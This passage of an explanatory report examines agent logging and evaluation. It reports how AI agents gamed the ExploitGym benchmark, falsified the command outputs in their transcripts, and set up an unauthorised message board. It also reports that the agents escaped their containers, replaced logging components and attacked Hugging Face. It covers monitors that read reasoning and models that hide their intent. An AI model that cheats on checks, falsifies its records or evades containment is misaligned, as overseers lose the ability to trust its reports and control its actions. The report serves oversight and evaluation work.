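The stored transcripts were much more useful once people knew what to look for. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased during the training of the models involved. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. OpenAI could establish this months later because it had kept the reasoning as well as the scores.

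The records also suggest that unsolved tasks were a cause of this behavior. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with such tasks had nothing to gain from honest work and kept looking for another way. They may also have run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

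Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

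OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had already found a way to produce the text that counted as proof of success and had little need to steal it. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

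That belief was wrong, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the text they already had. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have recorded a great success, which makes this a clear example of the first of the three threats.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had better access to an AI company's records than most outside investigators get, but still could not answer some basic questions.

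| Open question | Why the records didn't settle it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly what order did things happen? | Transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions | A timestamp on every action |
| Did agents falsify more of their transcripts than the investigators found? | Careful falsification is hard to see | A separate record of the commands that ran |
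| Did any agent erase its recent history by forcing a reset? | A successful reset would also have erased the evidence | A continuous copy stored out of the agents' reach |
| Did agents edit or delete messages on the board? | OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had administrator access to the server | Earlier copies kept elsewhere |
| Why did many agents stop at once early on 12 July? | Some transcripts were cut off, and the investigators didn't have time to examine how the others ended | A logged reason for the end of each run |

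Because the times were missing, they estimated when each action took place and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how complete their collection was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Their first set of transcripts had been much smaller, about 285 runs that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way help reconstruct an attack, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents refused to join it or never heard of it. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out this limitation, OpenAI gave them every ExploitGym run from the two models that matched a simple search for the board. They write that the additional data substantially deepened their understanding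 and led them to revise the report.

The falsified commands described earlier, which appear in about 7% of the transcripts, are the most serious problem for anyone who relies on logs. At least 96 transcripts contain clear examples. In one, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the recorded output is a different word. The program that counted these cases missed several, so the true share is probably higher.

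Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had falsified their records without leaving a trace, there would probably also be some half-successful attempts. They found only small, obvious tests. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it. Still, the count and examples from Wijk and colleagues show that a reader of these transcripts would sometimes see false output.

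The volume of material created a different kind of uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One reviewing agent described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents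 on the board had approved the action.

Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them on purpose, though they saw no instance of it. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have finished in six days. Their conclusions about numbers and dates are more reliable than their impressions of what the agents were like, because they could check the numbers and dates against the messages.

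### Evidence from outside the agent's reach

The ExploitGym agents had read the paper that describes the benchmark and thought they knew what the scorer would look for, so they tried to falsify their transcripts. Evidence-gathering methods therefore have to withstand agents that try to alter the evidence as well as agents that adapt their behaviour to the check.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed HarnessAudit, a system for testing whether agents stay within their permissions, around this requirement. It takes all its evidence from channels that the agents can't manipulate or anticipate, and it doesn't rely on what they report about themselves. A test has three phases:

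1. Setup: HarnessAudit creates simulated services and assigns tools and permissions to each agent. From the same specification it derives the rules and checkpoints for grading, which the agents never see.
2. Execution: The agents work on the task. The software around them logs every tool call, every use of a file or record, every message between agents and every change of state. It also takes a snapshot of the environment before and after the run. It doesn't grade anything yet, so the agents get no feedback from which to guess the rules.
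3. Judging: After the run has ended, HarnessAudit loads the hidden rules and compares them with the logs and snapshots.

The snapshots matter because they don't depend on the list of commands. If an agent's transcript shows that it only read a customer's record, but the record differs between the two snapshots, the transcript is incomplete or inaccurate.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and harnesses on 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Agents that completed more tasks were not reliably safer, and violations accumulated as runs got longer. Most violations involved access to files or records, or information that one agent passed to another, and a test of final answers would have missed both kinds.

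HarnessAudit condenses its findings into one score, which can hide some of what the logs reveal:

score = safety × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. Safety is the average of separate ratings for tools, resources and information. Stability measures how well the agent copes with problems such as tool errors and planted instructions. Suppose an agent completes its task perfectly but leaks private information, and its three safety ratings are 1, 1 and 0.4. Its safety average and its overall score are both 0.8. An agent that breaks no rules but completes only 71% of its task also scores 0.8. A hospital choosing between the two would need to see the separate ratings.

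The design also has limits as a defence against capable agents. It fails if they can reach the software that keeps the logs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, which let them falsify log entries. Hidden rules also become easier to anticipate once someone publishes a description that future models can read, as happened with ExploitGym.

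### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that evaluators should fix their benchmarks instead of reading logs. If every task were solvable, every answer key correct and every shortcut closed, a pass could be taken at face value. The cases above partly support this objection. Correct answer keys would have prevented many of the misleading scores in τ-Bench, and ExploitGym's agents might never have looked for a message board if all of their tasks had been possible.

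They reply that this is right in theory but that designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. For example, ExploitGym's creators knew that a substantial share of the tasks might be impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given flaw can be exploited. But apparently nobody expected agents to respond by setting up a message board and attacking another company.

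People also learn that a benchmark needs fixing by reading logs, which the objection leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues found the faults in τ-Bench this way, and METR discovered the holes in its own tasks by inspecting GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. A benchmark may need less of this scrutiny as its faults come to light, but the logs are worth reading again with each new model, which can expose new holes.

### Does it matter how an agent succeeds?

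Another objection is that results are what matter in the real world. An agent that finds an unexpected route to the goal has shown ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate the route. Evaluators worried about safety can test for it separately.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a lucky or illegitimate success predicts little. An agent that copied the answers from a public dataset will fail once the dataset is gone. To tell whether an agent would still succeed after a small change in the task or the harness, evaluators need to look at how it succeeded the first time.

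Which side is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A network defender needs to know what agents can break into by any means, so the attack on Hugging Face is more informative to them than any ExploitGym score. But GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to extract hidden answers is of no use to someone who wants to give it programming work, because real work rarely has hidden answers. A single pass rate isn't enough for either of them, but both can use the same runs if the evaluator has kept the logs and reports the cheating separately.

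Separate safety tests help, but they have the same weakness if they record only outcomes. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to attacks such as instructions hidden in web pages, and found that agents that did no harm had often failed to notice the attack.

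## Who may see the full record

OpenAI could work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face because it had stored their reasoning as well as their actions. Hardly anyone outside a model provider gets a log that complete. Someone else usually decides how much outsiders can see.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Messages, short notices about tool calls, and any log on their own machine | Enough detail to stop a wrong step early and check the work later | The harness maker |
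| Developer who builds on a model | The requests their software sends and the replies, with at most a summary of the model's reasoning | The exact context of each call, and a way to replay it | The model provider |
| Outside evaluator | Logs of their own tests, and a company's internal logs if it agrees | Full instructions, reasoning, and runs the company hasn't picked for them | The company under evaluation |
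| Regulator | What a company hands over when asked | Logs from before the incident, and a right to read them | Legislators, and the company where the law is silent |

### What users see while an agent works

In early 2026, Anthropic shortened Claude Code's display of file operations. According to a comparison by Tessl, which makes a package manager for agent skills, the old display listed every file the agent read, such as package.json and README.md, with the number of lines. The new one gave only the number of files and moved the rest behind a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic (2026) mentions these "collapsed" groups of file operations in Claude Code's changelog entry for 27 January. The update listed for 17 February restored some of the detail by showing the current file or search pattern while the agent is working on it.

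Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the shorter display on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny). When Claude Code first came out, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. It now often ran for minutes or hours, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for more than a month. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but admitted that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

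The critics in that discussion mostly wanted the file names back rather than more output. One of them worked on a large company's code, where many files from unrelated parts of the business contain the word "payment". He checked in the first few seconds whether the agent had opened the right ones, and interrupted it if it hadn't. Others asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files. By then Anthropic had changed the program's verbose mode to show file names without all the other detail. Cherny later agreed that the mode should have had a new name, since users who remembered the old mode expected a lot of text.

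The critics have the better argument about the default. A file name takes up little room, and a user can act on it. Cherny's colleague Cat Wu told Willison in an interview that, with the first version of Claude Code, she often refused the agent's requests and asked whether it had checked a particular file. Better models need less of this supervision, but Cherny gave no figures for how many users preferred the shorter display. People who use a screen reader can't skim, so having to choose between a bare count and a long stream of output is harder on them.

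This dispute was only about display, since Claude Code still had the file names and users could show them with a setting. A change to how the program handles the model's reasoning also affected what was stored. In February, Claude Code began using an option that hides the reasoning, and Anthropic later listed summaries of it as off by default in interactive sessions. Cherny called this a "UI-only change" because the model thinks just as much as before, but he also explained that session files saved on the user's machine don't contain the reasoning when the option is on.

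A user analyzed saved sessions and claimed that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that the hidden reasoning had probably influenced the analysis. He also named two changes that would have affected thinking: the model now set how long it thought, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort. The user suspected that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning to conceal a cut in thinking. Users couldn't settle the dispute from their own files, which no longer contained the reasoning.

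### Reasoning that developers can't read

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, developers who called Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly received its full reasoning, while those who called the Claude 4 models received a summary. Most newer models return no readable reasoning by default.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, describes three settings. The progress notes in the table are short messages that some models write between tool calls for the person watching.

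| Setting | Reasoning | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized | A summary | A summary |
| Omitted, the default on newer models | No text | No text |
| Updates, a test feature | No text | A summary |

No setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summaries. With each block of reasoning, the developer also receives an encrypted copy of the full text. The developer's software sends this copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue where it left off. On several recent models, asking for the reasoning in the ordinary reply may lead to a refusal.

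McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that he looked for the reasoning in his own session logs and found 600 encrypted characters and no text. He objects that any text that does appear is a summary, which users may mistake for the original. Developers pay for every reasoning token, so they can estimate from the bill how much the model reasoned, but not what it reasoned about.

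OpenAI similarly gives users only a summary of the reasoning, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Developers can read the raw reasoning from gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the models OpenAI hosts won't offer this for the time being.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company withholds Claude's full reasoning mainly because competitors can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reports that some do so on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. A model trained this way may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards, such as those against helping with cyberattacks. Reasoning can also contain private information. The reason for omitting even the summary is that the reply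 starts sooner.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, explains why the company hid the model's raw thoughts from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor those thoughts, so it did not want to train the model to make them presentable, and it was unwilling to show users the resulting text. It also cited competitive advantage.

Users reply that they need the reasoning to do their work. In the discussion with Cherny, one wrote that the reasoning had hinted at the cause in every failure he had seen. Another wrote that reading it often made him notice he had left an instruction out of his request. Zechner, however, doubts that the reasoning that providers do return represents what happens out of users' view.

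The worry about distillation is credible, because text that helps a developer understand a model's mistakes could also help a competitor train a rival model. This worry justifies withholding the raw reasoning from anonymous customers, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an evaluator who has signed a contract or a known customer investigating a single incident.

### Encrypted reasoning and replay

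Anthropic's protection against distillation also makes replay harder. Customers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it. Since 31 August 2026, Anthropic has therefore checked that everything before the block is unchanged. The check applies to new accounts on several recent models, and to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If the earlier text has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the server drop the affected reasoning.

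Suppose the shop's developer wants to replay the call that first changed a price, with the owner's instruction restored to the summary. The model produced several blocks of reasoning after that summary, and the edit invalidates all of them. If the server drops them, the replay has the instruction but lacks the reasoning, so either difference could explain a change in the outcome.

The developer can avoid this problem by making a harmless edit at the same place in the comparison version, so that the server drops the same blocks from both. The server's response lists the dropped blocks, so the developer can easily check that they match. The comparison is then fair, but neither version reproduces the call that went wrong.

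On four of the newest models, only the account that produced a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that block. If an outside investigator replays the shop's log from any other account, the server drops the reasoning without returning an error. Anthropic set this limit partly to protect privacy, because someone who shares a log can't see what the encrypted text contains.

The encrypted blocks are still worth keeping in a log. The customer can't read them without Anthropic's key, and Anthropic may no longer have a copy. In principle, the two could recover the reasoning after an incident if Anthropic agreed to decrypt the customer's copy.

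### How much the raw reasoning would reveal

Even the raw text would be an incomplete account of what drove the model. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions, confirmed that a model had used a hint, and then checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. In figures quoted during the discussion with Cherny, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

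A model can answer a question that contains a hint without writing much down. It has less choice on long, difficult tasks, because it has to work through the steps in text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. They also found that training a model not to express bad intentions could teach it to cheat without mentioning them.

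Kirgis and colleagues argue that reasoning is especially useful to evaluators because an agent's intent often appears there before it affects any action. If an agent considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly, its answer is the same as that of an agent that never considered deception, so evaluators can tell the two apart only by their reasoning.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans. But in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna still favoured significant results while writing that it was restraining its search. In September, OpenAI reported that misbehaviour had become harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

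A stated plan to cheat is therefore good evidence, but its absence proves little. Users of Claude Code have also noticed mismatches between the model's reasoning and its actions in everyday work. One told Cherny that the model often listed things it needed to look at and then didn't look at them. He saw this as a reason to show the reasoning, since he could then interrupt the agent and send it back.

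Summaries make this gap harder to assess. If a summary contains no sign of cheating, a customer who can't read the original can't tell whether the model didn't write about it or the summarising model left it out.

### When privacy slows a diagnosis

An agent's log contains whatever the agent has read. The shop's log, if complete, would include 300 customers' payments. A coding agent's log can include unpublished source code and passwords from configuration files. In January 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that could expose passwords and access keys in Claude Code's debug logs. By March, Claude Code no longer wrote those logs by default. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a user who turns on debug logging after a failure has no debug log of that failure.

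In 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in how it was running the models on its servers. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't freely examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

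It is hard to tell how much limited access to conversations slowed debugging in 2025. The three faults also overlapped, and Anthropic's evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Wider access might have helped, but it would not have removed these other difficulties. Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

Anthropic probably had permission to use the data, since its *Privacy Policy* lists finding and repairing errors among its purposes for using personal data. The restriction came from the company's internal controls, which apply differently once a user has reported a conversation. This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on users noticing a problem and being willing to share the conversation.

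Other companies also ask users to give up some privacy when they report a fault. In January 2026, a user reported in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* that the code editor Cursor had also stopped showing the names of files the agent had read. The form for reporting a problem with the AI asked for the identifier of a request made "with privacy disabled". A user who always keeps privacy on has to reproduce the fault with it off, which may be impossible if the fault is rare.

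### How long anyone keeps the text

Providers may delete records after a set time, before anyone asks for them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the text of API requests and replies for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store the text after handling the request. If such a customer found a fault a month later, only the customer's own log could still contain the text.

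Encrypted reasoning lets customers continue a conversation that the provider hasn't stored. OpenAI describes it as useful for those who can't use its stored conversations. But in July 2025, a developer reported in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that OpenAI would not supply the encrypted reasoning for conversations it had stored. Without a copy, the developer could not resume such a conversation after 30 days.

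Logs on the user's own machine also expire. Claude Code deletes session files after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting. In the discussion with Cherny, the user who had analyzed Claude's thinking told other users that he could compare the months before and after the decline only because he still had his older logs.

Companies often don't know which logs they have kept. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigating incidents in which employees used AI tools without approval. Companies have promised logs to her team, then reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. The firewall's records of connections to AI services are usually the first to disappear, and they often give the clearest evidence of what data left the company and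 when.

### Protecting a log without emptying it

A company can protect private data without discarding the whole log, but every method costs an investigator something.

| Method | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|
| Remove names and numbers before storage | Facts that depend on them |
| Replace each name with a consistent code | The person's identity, though not the pattern of events |
| Encrypt the text and give someone else the key | Time to get approval, and the ability to search before decryption |
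| Delete the text after a fixed period | Anything noticed after that |
| Let approved people read it under supervision | Free choice of time, tools and sometimes data |

Removing too much can hide the fault. If the shop's logging software blanks out customers' names and card numbers, payments 211 and 212 might look like two people buying the same thing. If the software instead replaces each customer's details with a code, such as "customer 48", a developer can see that both payments came from the same customer without learning who that is. The software has to use the same code for each customer every time, including in the logs of sub-agents and later sessions.

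An ordinary hash is a poor code for this purpose because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays out of the log. Even then, a customer's purchases may be unusual enough to identify them.

Automatic redaction also makes mistakes. It can miss a password in an unusual format, or remove an account number that the agent had copied wrongly. The redacted text is also no longer an exact copy of the request the model received. For serious incidents, a company would do better to keep the original encrypted for a limited time and give most staff the redacted version.

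Encryption protects the text if someone steals the storage, and it lets the company separate the people who run the system from those who may read the conversations. An investigator then has to ask for specific runs, which is difficult at the start, when nobody yet knows which runs matter. Unencrypted details such as times, tool names and the length of each result can help narrow the search, though they also reveal something about users.

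### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who run their own tests control the log, except for what the provider adds or withholds. But they need a company's permission to study how its agents behave in internal use or with real customers. The company then decides what they may see, for how long, and often what they may publish.

Anthropic has let outside partners analyse the use of Claude through a system called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's staff reviewed the results before sharing them, partly to protect users' privacy. They shared most of the results that described people misusing Claude, but removed descriptions of how users had got around Anthropic's safeguards. Whenever they removed something, they gave the partner a brief reason.

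Giving reasons for removals is good practice because it lets the partners know that something is missing, so they can ask about it. But they can't check the reasons without seeing the removed text. A third party could, such as an auditor who may read the text but not copy it.

Choosing which runs to share matters as much as redacting them. Wijk and colleagues got more than OpenAI's first selection of transcripts by asking. An evaluator with less standing, or only one day on site, might not have succeeded. An access agreement could avoid this by letting the evaluator draw a random sample and requiring the company to report the total number of runs.

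Evaluators also have a stronger claim than ordinary customers to see the raw reasoning. They work in small numbers under contract, so the risk of distillation is low, and they need to know whether a summary has left out signs of deception. The provider can let them read the text on its own premises, as OpenAI did for Wijk and colleagues. Evaluators then see the evidence, but the provider still decides who qualifies.

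### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains the most detailed general duties to log what AI systems do, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. These duties would not cover the shop's agent or most coding agents.

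| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider of the high-risk system | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for the same minimum period |

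Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for those that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. It lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

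These articles probably don't require companies to keep an agent's full context. They don't mention system prompts, memories, summaries or chains of thought. A company could argue that recording the time and type of each event is enough, which might be true for a simple system. But if an agent rejects a job applicant, a regulator could answer that nobody can identify the risk without knowing what the agent had read about the applicant. The Act's wording allows either reading, so what companies must keep will depend largely on technical standards and on how authorities apply the Act.

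The phrase "under their control" narrows the duties further. If a company builds a recruitment agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the company is the provider of the high-risk system, and an employer who uses it is the deployer. Neither controls the model's raw reasoning or the text that the model's maker adds on its own server. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Companies could use that agreement to obtain fuller records, but the Act doesn't require it to cover reasoning.

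Six months can also be too short for an agent with memory. A recruitment agent might save a false note about an applicant in January and use it in September. The employer could lawfully have deleted the January log by then, in which case nobody could find out where the note came from.

National authorities that give reasons can demand the logs a provider controls, but not logs that nobody kept. Under data protection law, they will also ask whether a company's measures were appropriate to the risk. Wityak told Help Net Security that companies do better in such reviews if they have written down why they didn't adopt a particular safeguard. Written reasons would presumably also help a company that decides to keep less than the full context.

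### The earlier proposal for visibility

Some AI policy researchers had asked for broader records before agents were widely used. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governments and the public would need to know where, why, how and by whom agents were being used, and they assessed three measures for providing this information.

| Measure | Purpose | What has happened since |
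|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Let others know that they are dealing with an agent, and which one | Some adoption: ChatGPT's agent, for example, signs its web requests so that websites can verify their origin |
| Real-time monitoring | Detect and stop harmful activity as it happens | OpenAI now checks its agents' stored reasoning and actions automatically |
| Activity logs | Let people investigate afterwards | Many harnesses keep them, but the contents vary, and the EU's duties cover only high-risk systems |

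Chan and colleagues suggested keeping more detailed logs where an agent could do more harm, but warned that these logs could invade users' privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold them. Both concerns have proved relevant. Model providers now hold the fullest records and decide whether outsiders may read them.

They also foresaw that people would run agents on their own machines, beyond the reach of a large provider. They suggested that companies supplying computing power or online services could then require an identifier or a log for access. For instance, a payment company could refuse refund requests from an agent that doesn't identify its operator.

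If the traffic in the attack on Hugging Face had carried a verified identifier, Hugging Face could have known whom to call on the first day instead of nine days later. But the agents had left their test environment by a route that OpenAI hadn't approved, so an identifier that the harness attaches to approved requests would not have been on that traffic.
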